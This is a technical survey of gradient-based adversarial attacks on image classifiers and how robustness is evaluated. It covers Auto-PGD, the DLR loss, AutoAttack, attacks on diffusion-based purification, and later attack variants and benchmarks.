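With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did worse than the best fixed version on 11 of the 43 models. The gap was less than 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six. On those six, the best fixed version was always PGD without momentum and with a step size of 2ε.

If a tester had run all six PGD versions and kept the lowest robust accuracy for each model, the average would have been about 53.6%, slightly below Auto-PGD's 54.00%, because these few models outweigh Auto-PGD's many small gains elsewhere. Without the six exceptions, Auto-PGD's average would have been lower by about 0.3 points.

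Croce and Hein attribute most of these cases to gradient masking. A fixed step of 2ε is usually a poor choice because the image keeps jumping from corner to corner without settling. They describe it as an informed random search. If the gradients near an image are misleading, small steps get stuck, while 100 large jumps try many corners and may find an adversarial example by chance. Auto-PGD starts with the same jumps but soon halves the step size if the loss doesn't rise steadily. It then searches near the best image found so far, which helps only if the gradients there are useful.

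One of the exceptions is the CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 66.9%, whose accuracy fell to 26.93% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that includes two forms of Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy, no step size brought accuracy close to 26.93%. The best fixed-step version lowered it to 61.03%, while Auto-PGD left it at 67.77%, slightly above the published figure. With the DLR loss, the step size made a large difference. PGD without momentum lowered accuracy to 54.84% with steps of ε/10, 49.01% with ε/4 and 35.15% with 2ε, while Auto-PGD ended between 36% and 37%. A tester who used the common step of ε/10 would have overstated this model's robustness by almost 20 points compared with the largest step.

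On a model with informative gradients, a step size of 2ε should do worse than ε/4. If it does better by several points, the tester has good reason to suspect gradient masking and to try another loss or a gradient-free attack. Auto-PGD alone cannot show this difference because it produces a single result, but one additional PGD run with a fixed step of 2ε would be enough to check.

### How much the constants matter

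Users don't have to tune Auto-PGD because Croce and Hein fixed the initial step size, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold and the three numbers that determine the checkpoints. Other values might work better.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* tested the checkpoint numbers with an automatic search of 100 trials on each of five robust CIFAR-10 models. The attack was a successor of Auto-PGD with a different search direction but the same halving rule. The final values were 0.43 for the first checkpoint, 0.24 for the amount by which the gaps shrink and 0.08 for the shortest gap. In a 100-step run, these put the checkpoints at steps 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the wide search lasts nearly twice as long as in Auto-PGD and the step size can halve only six times.

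The new values changed robust accuracy very little. With the margin loss, they lowered it by at most 0.16 points on any of the five models and raised it by 0.01 points on one. With the DLR loss, they lowered it by 0.03 to 0.21 points. No other combination from the search improved on the original by as much as 0.3 points. Since the comparison used the same models as the search, it probably overstates the benefit of the new values. The exact positions of the checkpoints therefore hardly matter for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The search didn't include models with masked gradients, where a longer phase of large steps might make more difference.

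Most later work has kept the original numbers. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) replaced Auto-PGD's search direction but kept its step-size rule, including the first step of 2ε. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still describe the algorithm with the same constants. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses Auto-PGD to generate adversarial examples for training. For the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, it uses a version of the attack from earlier work that changes only the pixels with the steepest slopes at each step, since changing every pixel by the same amount would quickly use up the permitted total.

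## 2020 to 2025: failures that more steps do not fix

Auto-PGD removes one reason attacks fail, a badly chosen step size, but it still relies on the gradient of a loss. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on a CIFAR-10 model, and the model still classified 89.48% of the images correctly. With a different loss and a separate run for each wrong class, they reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

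Extra steps don't help if the gradient rounds to zero, or if the loss directs the attack towards a class whose score cannot exceed the correct class's score. They also help little if the model is randomized and its gradient changes each time the attack computes it.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities that a network computes from its logits. The probability of class i is p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)), and the loss is −log p(y). Its gradient with respect to the image is

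∇CE = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), summed over the wrong classes i.

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p(y), so this equals

∇CE = Σ p(i) · ∇(z(i) − z(y)).

The gradient is therefore a sum of the directions towards the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's probability. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic. But networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵ and much smaller numbers become zero.

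In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the dog's probability falls to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient is then zero, so the attack never changes the image, however many steps it takes.

Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits can make PGD fail, using a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change any prediction. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had very little effect. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate result. On the full test set, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy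 only to 79.67%, while the same algorithm with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%.

Dividing the logits adds another setting to tune. If the divisor is too small, the gradient still vanishes. If it is very large, all classes become almost equally probable, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once instead of the closest one.

### A loss that ignores scale

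Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this choice:

DLR = −(z(y) − largest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the gap that the margin loss uses, and the denominator measures how spread out the logits are. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either.

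For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the dog logit rises from 3 to 6, the loss becomes −(5 − 6)/(6 − 1) = +0.2. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong.

The margin loss uses the logits directly, so it also avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. In the tests on 43 models, it did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

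The untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy to 0.49% on the model that kept 89.48% under cross-entropy. Running the attack once per wrong class removed only the remaining half point, so the cross-entropy loss caused nearly all of the original attack's failure.

### When the attack chases the wrong class

A gradient can also be accurate and still lead to the wrong place, as in the two-pixel example, where runs climbed towards class B although only class C could overtake the correct one. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack avoids this by aiming at each wrong class in turn. Croce and Hein did the same with a targeted version of their loss for a target class t:

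targeted DLR = −(z(y) − z(t)) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-largest logit. If the logits were 5, 3 and 1 and the target were the truck, with a logit of 1, the original denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then stay at −1, with zero gradient, as long as the order of the classes stayed the same. Including the fourth-largest logit in the denominator prevents this.

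The table compares five untargeted runs from random starting points with nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class. Every run used 100 steps of Auto-PGD.

| CIFAR-10 model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|
| published accuracy 57.23% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| published accuracy 68.7% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| published accuracy 60.6% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% |

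The targeted attack used 900 steps per image instead of 500, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain differences of 12 points. Gowal and colleagues had found that even hundreds of ordinary restarts lowered accuracy less than one targeted run per class. Targeting gave lower accuracy on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attack gave lower accuracy on six of nine models, which matches the earlier results for MultiTargeted.

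### AutoAttack and 49 published models

No single loss or search method works on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings and called the set AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in a single run
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in one run for each of nine target classes
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also with nine target classes
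- Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, in a single run of 5,000 evaluations

Each gradient run has 100 steps, for a total of 1,900 steps per image. If a dataset has more than ten classes, the targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. In RobustBench, each attack runs only on the images on which all previous attacks failed, so most of the computation goes into the most robust images.

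AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. On 49 published models without random components, this gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The individual attacks were much less reliable than the combination:

| Attack | Models with a lower accuracy than published | Largest gap to the best attack on any model |
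|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | less than 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

For six of the 13 models with drops of more than 10 points, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave an accuracy within 4 points of the published figure, usually slightly above it. The full set of attacks lowered accuracy to between 12 and 40 points below the published figures. The original tests of these models probably failed because of the loss function rather than too few steps.

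The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its developers had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradient computations per image. An attack with enough steps and restarts can therefore match AutoAttack on a model with useful gradients, but it takes much more computation.

### What MNIST reveals about gradient search

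Square Attack was the best single attack on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for best on the ninth. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 88.56%, while both forms of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, this is strong evidence of gradient masking. Gradient search therefore seems to miss some adversarial examples even on this adversarially trained model, which may explain why restarts had helped so much on MNIST.

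Croce and colleagues used this comparison to add a warning to RobustBench, which marks a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack finds many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed. One such CIFAR-10 model keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it further to 7.40%.

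A certificate gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, which limits how many adversarial examples an attack can have missed. For the MNIST model with a lower bound of 93.32%, the published attack result was 96.38%. Croce and Hein measured 94.88% with the best gradient attack in AutoAttack, 93.97% with Square Attack and 93.96% with all four attacks together.

AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images. The best single gradient attack missed them for between 92 and 156 images. These results cover only one model, which was built for certification, and AutoAttack may miss many more on models without such a proof.

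### Averaging the gradients of a random model

Some defences add random noise or random changes to the image each time they classify it. The gradient then depends on the random draw, and a step that would fool the model under one draw may do nothing under the next. The usual remedy is to compute N gradients at the same image with different random draws and follow their average:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(φₙ(x)), y)

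Here f is the classifier and φₙ is the random change in draw n. This method, called expectation over transformation, reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √N but takes N times as much computation.

Suppose the true slope for a pixel is 1 and random draws add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient has the correct sign 63% of the time, while an average of 20 gradients has it 93% of the time. Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise, but an attack with large steps moves mostly at random.

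Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in three of their nine tests of models with a random component. They didn't average in the other six because the random component had little influence. They left FAB out of the three tests with averaging because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily restore the correct prediction. They also avoided targeted losses, since cross-entropy worked best here. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the prediction has changed, so the error is more likely to persist under other draws. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. For one adversarially trained model, it fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

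### Purification with diffusion models

The random defences that have been hardest to test clean the image before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image to mask the attacker's changes. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

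An attacker needs the gradient of this whole process, which takes a lot of memory to compute. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They also checked how many gradients to average and found that accuracy stopped falling at five. This check did not reveal the attack's weakness. Later tests broke about a third of the images that had survived it.

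In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with direct gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning process. Using PGD with 200 steps and 20 gradients per step, they measured 46.84% accuracy, compared with 74.38% for PGD with the adjoint method. For GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide the cleaning, accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

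The earlier GDMP test computed the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works on blurring and JPEG compression but fails here because diffusion models considerably change even unaltered images.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on DiffPure, with AutoAttack leaving DiffPure at 63.60%. One possible reason is that Auto-PGD halves its step size when it finds no new highest loss, and with a random model, one lucky draw can give a high loss that later steps don't beat. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise uses PGD instead of AutoAttack, with exact gradients and ten samples per step.

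The table lists the main tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The tests used different classifiers and between 256 and 512 images, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Test | Steps | Gradients per step | An image counts as broken if | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | 200 | 20 | one purification fails | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | 200 | 20 | one purification fails | 71.29% | 45.83% |
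| Wang and colleagues | up to 150 | 10 | average over ten purifications | 52.73% | 42.54% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 10 | not stated | one purification fails | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 100 | 10 | any of ten purifications fails | 31.05% | 17.19% |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also tested whether more computation would strengthen the attack. Averaging 40 gradients per step instead of 20 gave 45.64%, and running 400 steps instead of 200 gave 46.16%. Both are within the random variation of the 45.83% result, so 4,000 gradient computations per image were enough for this attack. DiffPure's original test had also levelled off, but about 25 points higher because its gradients were inaccurate.

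In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over random draws can itself make an attack fail. Suppose a model misclassifies an image on half of its random draws if a pixel gets brighter, and on the other half if the pixel gets darker. The two gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, even though making it brighter would succeed half of the time.

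Their attack therefore gives more weight to draws that share a weakness. It lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with ordinary averaging. It nearly reached its best result within about 20 steps, while PGD did not get that far in 150.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) instead blame errors in the gradient code. They found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined, including the one by Wang and colleagues. With corrected gradients, ten steps were enough to lower accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test.

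Kassis and colleagues then compared ordinary and selective averaging using the corrected code. When the defence took a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% under ordinary averaging and 38.28% under selective averaging, a difference of three images. On GDMP, the selective attack was clearly worse. But when one failure in ten purifications was enough for the attack to succeed, selective averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for ordinary averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, but it amounts to 18 of 256 images, so selective averaging may still have some advantage.

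Robust accuracy is also harder to define for random models. An ordinary model that misclassifies an image once will do so every time, but a random model may classify the same image correctly on the next attempt. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified unaltered images correctly 90.98% of the time, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly in all ten attempts. If each purification fails independently with probability 10%, the probability that at least one of ten fails is 65%.

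The right way to measure a randomized model's robustness depends on whether an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to avoid randomness where possible, because it helps such attackers and makes testing harder. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models.

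Tests of purifiers still take a lot of computation and give noisy results. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a 100-step attack that ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. Between steps 50 and 100, accuracy fluctuated around an average of 28.1%, with a low of 21.9%. Reporting the lowest value would have exaggerated the attack's success. *NADD* (2026) uses 20 samples per step and tests on only 512 images because of the computation required.

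Kassis and colleagues also replaced the limit on each pixel with a limit on visible difference and made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. This lowered the accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP to at most 3.13%, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same attack but proposes a newer one that resists it substantially better. The attack permits a different set of changes, so these results don't show how robust the purifiers are at ε = 8/255.

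### Deciding whether a failed attack needs more steps

When an attack fails, a tester has to decide whether to continue the run or change the method. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks for this:

| What the tester observes | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the part of the model that causes this with an approximation |
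| The loss varies by 10% or more between almost identical images | Average the gradients |
| The run found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Correct the attack's code |
| The best loss was still improving near the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Adapt the attack to the real model |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

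Only the fourth observation calls for more steps. To test for it, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss found so far at every step and calculate

D = improvement in the last 10 steps / improvement over the whole run

If D is at least 1%, the run has not finished. Checking D takes no extra computation, whereas the doubling test requires a second or longer run.

The last observation works because an attack that can change an image without limit could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. An adversarial example therefore certainly exists, and if the attack doesn't find one, the attack must be at fault.

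The order of the checks matters. The tester first looks for missing or unstable gradients on a few images, then runs the main attack and checks whether it finished. The tester runs the unlimited attack last, if the main attack still fails and no other check has found a problem.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The results for three of them show how different the remedies can be:

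- A group of networks trained to disagree with one another had kept 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD. The loss was still improving on every image, and 100 steps lowered accuracy to 0%.
- A network trained by defensive distillation, which makes its predictions extremely confident, had kept 95%. The gradient was missing, and an attack on the logits instead of the probabilities lowered accuracy to 1%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 99%.
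- The network that keeps only the largest values in each layer had kept 67%. Its loss was unstable, some runs had discarded adversarial examples they had already found, and others had not finished. Averaging over 2,000 nearby images, correcting the code and adding steps together lowered accuracy to 9%.

Pintor and colleagues found that a bug in four widely used libraries made their PGD code discard successful examples. The code returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so a longer run can lower the attack's measured success rate.

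The DLR loss failed on two of the seven defences. One adds an extra class for suspicious images and gives nearly equal scores to all classes on unfamiliar inputs, so the denominator of the loss becomes extremely small. Auto-PGD left this defence at 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. For the other, which detects adversarial examples, the figures were 68% and 3%. AutoAttack's single run with cross-entropy is therefore useful, even though cross-entropy was much less reliable than the targeted DLR loss on the 49 models.

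The checks can also lead to the wrong remedy. In the single-pixel example with the loss u − u²/8, an attack with a step size of 6 alternates between 0 and 6. Its best loss stops improving after the first step, so the attack passes the fourth check. Without a limit on u, the attack still alternates and fails, so the recommended fix is to change the loss, even though a smaller step would have been enough.

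Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench. The runs had finished, but on every model the attack without a limit failed on at least two of ten images. They concluded that the models' published results were unreliable. They found no attack that lowered the models' accuracy further, so it remains unclear how much the published figures overstate robustness.

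## 2020 to 2026: other search directions, schedules and fair comparisons

After Auto-PGD, researchers looked for attacks that cause more images to be misclassified in the same number of steps. They changed the direction of each step, the loss, the starting points and the way the step size shrinks. On adversarially trained image classifiers, most of these changes lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points. With gains this small, an attack can easily look better only because it uses more computation.

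### A direction that can leave a corner

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which keeps Auto-PGD's step-size rule but adds a multiple of the previous search direction to the gradient. If gₜ is the gradient after t steps and sₜ the search direction, then

sₜ = gₜ + βₜ · sₜ₋₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(sₜ) ]

βₜ = −(gₜ · dₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ · dₜ), where dₜ = gₜ₋₁ − gₜ

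The products in the last line are sums over all pixels. This choice of β puts sₜ at a right angle to dₜ, the latest change in the gradient. On a quadratic function, a step in that direction doesn't undo the progress of the previous step.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the last gradient and search direction were both (3, 2), and the new gradient is (2, 1). PGD raises both pixels. If both are already at the upper edge of the ball, the projection puts them back and the image stays in that corner of the ball. For ACG, dₜ is (1, 1) and β is −3/5, so the new direction is (2, 1) − 0.6 · (3, 2) = (0.2, −0.2). The second pixel moves down and the image leaves the corner.

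This escape depends on β being negative. Many conjugate gradient programs set negative values of β to zero. On the model where ACG gained most, doing this raised the measured robust accuracy from 44.2% to 49.3%, close to the 50.3% measured with Auto-PGD.

The main test covered 64 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ACG and Auto-PGD both used the margin loss and five runs of 100 steps, and took almost the same time. ACG gave a lower robust accuracy on 63 of the models. Across the CIFAR-10 models, the median difference was 0.44 percentage points and the largest was 6.1. On about three quarters of the 64 models, one run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

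The wrong class that the margin loss targets changed during the run for 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images under ACG and 1.4% under Auto-PGD. In 96% of the cases where ACG broke an image that Auto-PGD had missed, the two attacks ended with different target classes. ACG may add little to AutoAttack because AutoAttack already includes targeted attacks, which also try different wrong classes. Replacing AutoAttack's cross-entropy run with ACG changed the result by at most 0.04 points on seven of eight models and by 0.32 points on the other.

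Nearly all of ACG's benefit comes from the large early steps. On the model with the 6.1-point gain, an attack that used ACG's direction only while the step size was 2ε, then switched to the plain gradient, did exactly as well as ACG. An attack that started with the plain gradient and switched to ACG's direction at the same point gained only 1.2 points over Auto-PGD.

### Five runs of 100 steps or one of 500

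The same paper compared five ACG runs of 100 steps with a single run of 500 steps that started at the centre of the ball and used no randomness. The results differed by at most 0.3 points on 63 of the 64 models and by 0.45 points on the other. On CIFAR-10, each option was better on 20 models and they tied on two. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the five shorter runs were slightly better on 19 of 22 models. The paper concludes that the variety in ACG's search comes from its direction and does not depend on random starting points.

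The comparison alone does not establish that the direction matters, because it includes no 500-step run of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD might also do equally well with one long run, since random restarts lowered accuracy only slightly on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The frequent changes of target class are better evidence that the direction matters.

### A ranking that depends on the number of steps

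The number of steps can change how two of the CIFAR-10 models rank. Ding and colleagues trained network A to increase the distance between inputs and its decision boundary. Network B came from a fast form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. The table gives their robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, 5×100 | 50.33% | 46.18% |
| ACG, one run of 100 steps | 46.60% | 45.58% |
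| ACG, one run of 500 steps | 44.68% | 45.19% |
| ACG, 5×100 | 44.23% | 45.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 43.93% |

Network A is one point ahead of the other network after 100 steps of ACG but half a point behind after 500. Half a point is too small a gap to show which network is more robust, but under AutoAttack A is 2.5 points behind. With 500 steps of Auto-PGD, A was more than four points ahead. A ranking based on a single attack and step count can therefore be wrong even when both models are tested with identical settings.

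### Changing the loss during a run

An attack can also change its loss partway through. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divided a run of T steps into K equal stages. Each stage uses its own loss and continues from the last image of the previous stage. With 100 steps and two losses, for example, PGD uses cross-entropy for 50 steps and then the margin loss for 50.

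They tested this on 25 robust models, using plain PGD with a fixed step size of ε/4 and no restarts. Compared with the better of the two losses alone, the combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than ending with it on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are similar.

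To test whether the second stage benefits from the first, Antoniou and colleagues also ran two separate 50-step attacks from the original image and counted an image as broken if either succeeded. On CIFAR-10, this left accuracy about 0.28 points higher than when the second stage continued from the first. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from using two different losses, and the rest from continuing where the first stage had stopped.

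The step-size schedule mattered less. When Antoniou and colleagues used all three common losses in one run, replacing the fixed step size with one that shrank smoothly from 2ε to zero lowered accuracy by a further 0.15 points on average. Even with the fixed step size, their attack was stronger than a 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy or DLR on every CIFAR-10 model they tested.

### A margin between probabilities

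Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, wanted an attack fast enough to test models on a million images. Their loss is the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

probability margin = (largest probability of a wrong class) − p(y)

For the earlier logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cat, dog and truck, the loss is 0.117 − 0.867 = −0.75. If the dog logit rises to 6, the loss becomes +0.46. The gradient is a weighted sum of two directions. The cross-entropy direction is weighted by p(y), and the direction that raises the probability of the strongest wrong class is weighted by that class's probability. As the wrong class gains on the correct one, the attack concentrates more on the wrong class.

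The attack, called PMA, has two stages. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it uses only one of the two probabilities in the loss, and for the other 75 it uses both. Within each stage the step size follows a cosine curve:

α = ε · (1 + cos(π · j / J))

where j counts the steps taken in the stage and J is the stage's length. The step size falls from 2ε to almost zero, then jumps back to 2ε for the second stage. All the steps together add up to about 100ε, as in the long attacks that broke logit pairing.

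Xie and colleagues tested 29 adversarially trained models (ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet). PMA reduced accuracy more than any other 100-step attack on every model, but never by more than 0.19 points over the next-best attack. On CIFAR-10 it beat the alternating-loss attack by an average of 0.17 points. Its results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all 29 models, and it took about 3% of the time.

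The new loss doesn't solve the rounding problem of cross-entropy, because both parts of its gradient vanish on a very confident model. The 29 models don't include this case, so PMA may be much less reliable on a new defence than on these models.

The supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* also tests how to divide 100 steps between runs. On all six models, one run of 100 steps worked best. Two runs of 50 were slightly weaker, and five runs of 20 left accuracy between 0.23 and 0.46 points higher. Restarts therefore weaken the attack when they make each run very short, but ACG's runs of 100 steps were long enough that dividing the steps made little difference.

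### Reusing successful starting directions

Adaptive Auto Attack (Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes where each run starts. As Antoniou and colleagues describe it, the attack first moves the logits in a chosen direction, like output-diversified initialisation, but it chooses the direction using information from changes that have already fooled the model, rather than at random. It also uses a decreasing step size and saves computation by giving up on images that seem too hard to break, so any breakable image it gives up on will count as robust.

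The supplement by Xie and colleagues compares PMA with Adaptive Auto Attack and ACG on seven CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps per attack. On two of the models, the figures for Adaptive Auto Attack and ACG are identical, probably because of a copying error. On the other five, Adaptive Auto Attack left accuracy 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than PMA did, and ACG left it 0.9 to 1.0 points higher. The limit of 100 steps probably puts Adaptive Auto Attack at a disadvantage, because it needs results from earlier runs to choose good starting directions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with a larger budget.

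### A loss schedule for image segmentation

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel of a photograph, so an attack has to change thousands of predictions at once. With ordinary cross-entropy, pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient, and the attack spends much of its effort making them even more wrong. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss that has an adjustable parameter q. If p is the probability of a pixel's correct class, its loss is

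L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This multiplies the pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). At q = −2, a pixel with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.73, and one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.000001. As q approaches 1, all weights approach 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

No fixed value of q was best for every model and radius. Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the run, so that the attack starts with the pixels where the model's confidence is highest. They chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images. Auto-PGD's rule sets the step size, and every attack in the comparison ran for 300 steps from one random start.

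TsallisPGD gave or tied for the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of 21 cases (seven models at three radii each). Averaged over all 21, accuracy was 39.5% with cross-entropy and 29.2% with TsallisPGD. But an existing attack, which uses a masked form of cross-entropy to stop misclassified pixels from dominating, had reached 29.5%. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy thus came from reducing the influence of those pixels, and the schedule for q added about 0.3 points.

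### Step sizes from past gradients

PGD's sign steps don't shrink as the slope gets smaller. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, address this with AdaGrad, a method from machine-learning training that gives each pixel its own step size:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + (α / √t) · gₜ / √vₜ ]

Here gₜ is the pixel's gradient and vₜ is the average of its squared gradients so far. If vₜ used only the current gradient, gₜ/√vₜ would be +1 or −1, the sign PGD uses. If a pixel's first four gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, PGD moves it by the full α at the fourth step, while AdaGrad moves it by only about 0.06α.

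AdaGrad converges if the loss is concave, but a deep network's loss generally isn't. AdaGrad's step sizes don't depend on the planned number of steps, so one long run is enough for the doubling test, as with fixed-step PGD.

Tao and colleagues ran their attacks for ten steps, with α = ε/10 and ε = 8/255, on 1,000 ImageNet images. AdaGrad fooled an undefended ResNet-34 on 99.8% of them, compared with 98.7% for PGD and 99.6% for Auto-PGD. These settings are too weak for a robust model. AdaGrad keeps shrinking the step size, so a pixel with a constant gradient moves only about half of ε in ten steps. The paper also develops a version with momentum, and its main aim is to create images that fool other networks. The results don't show whether AdaGrad would lower the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained model.

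### What a step count leaves out

Step counts can differ even for the same attack. Xie and colleagues put AutoAttack at 4,900 steps, although its standard version has 1,900 gradient steps. Running time grows more slowly than the number of restarts, because an attack can skip images it has already broken. For network A in the ranking example, five runs of Auto-PGD took 3.3 times as long as one, since the first run had already broken about half of the images.

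In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues stop each attack after a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, including any used for restarts or internal tuning. That is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. The benchmark also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run, even if the attack itself returns a worse one.

To rank attacks, AttackBench records the smallest successful change each one finds for every image. It then plots robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change and measures the area under the curve, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. The score for attack a is

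score = (ρ · ε₀ − area for a) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the best results combined)

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The combined results take the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the size at which they break every image. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known result everywhere, and a score of 0 means that it found nothing within ε₀.

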